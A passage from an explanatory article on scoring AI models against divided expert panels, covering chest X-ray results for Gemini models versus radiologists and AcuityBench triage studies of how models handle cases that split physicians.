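| 4–1 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 72% | 98% |

The model seems almost as good as the radiologists on the split films, but it is far behind them on the unanimous films, where there is little doubt about the right answer. The older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the most divided items, although Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

Some of the gaps are less certain than they look. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.66 on all the films and the radiologists had 0.68, but on the 162 unanimous films Gemini 3 had 0.35 and the radiologists had 0.70. Only about six of the unanimous films showed an enlarged heart, so a few errors could produce much of that difference.

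Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of items in each group, whenever experts don't score high. This helps catch a model that is worse than the experts but is less useful for finding one that is better. On unanimous items, a model can beat the panel only where every expert was wrong, and the scoring would then count its correct answer as an error. On split items, a better model has more chances to be right where the majority was wrong, but the scoring counts those correct answers as errors too.

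The paper also expects any classifier to match the majority about 60% of the time on 3–2 items, and attributes models' higher scores to chance. But in the trap example, where experts split 70–30, a model that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of a 3–2 panel 70% of the time, while another expert matches it 58% of the time. So a model can reliably outscore experts on split items, either because it predicts the truth or because it predicts the popular answer. Scores against the majority can't distinguish these explanations, but CT scans of a random sample of the split films could.

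### How models treat cases that divide physicians

AcuityBench shows how models handle splits without instructions on how to respond. Its physicians chose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within a day or two, and going to the emergency department now. The physicians were so divided on 217 of the 914 cases that their agreement was 0.04, barely above chance.

In April 2026, Linzmayer and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the urgency of each case five times. None came close to the physicians' spread of answers. The researchers pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 15 per case. More than half of the pooled answers fell on one level in 91.2% of the divided cases, compared with 8.3% for the physicians' answers. The pooled answers also leaned towards more urgent care, by about a third of a level on average.

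Concentrated answers are not necessarily a fault. If a model could estimate the patients' risks better than the physicians, its answers should vary less than theirs. But the benchmark doesn't record what happened to the patients, so nobody can tell whether the models' estimates were better. Asking a model the same question 15 times also measures only how much its own answers vary. A model could advise the emergency department every time and still correctly estimate that two physicians in five would not, so evaluators have to ask for that estimate directly.

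The models seem to apply cut-offs that nobody chose. In 170 other cases, the reference label allowed two neighbouring levels of urgency. When its answer was one of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the more urgent level 75% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 37% of the time. Either level was acceptable, but a patient's chance of getting the more cautious advice depended on which model they used.

The form of the question also changed the advice. On cases with one agreed level, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended care that was not urgent enough 7% of the time when it chose from the four levels, and 26% of the time when it replied in ordinary conversation and another model judged how urgent the reply sounded. All 12 models shifted in this direction. A company that wants its model to apply a particular risk tolerance would have to set it explicitly and check it in both formats.

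Showing a model the physicians' votes may help, but the votes can also mislead it. GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 70 of the 217 divided cases after seeing them. The researchers then took 40 cases in which the physicians had unanimously recommended either staying at home or going to the emergency department, and gave GPT-5.4 false votes that made the panel look divided. It still gave the physicians' real answer in 32 of them. In six of the eight errors, it gave less urgent advice on an emergency case. GPT-5.4 may have made some of these errors anyway. But if false votes can make a model treat an emergency as less urgent, the model should assess the patient's risk before it sees how the panel voted.
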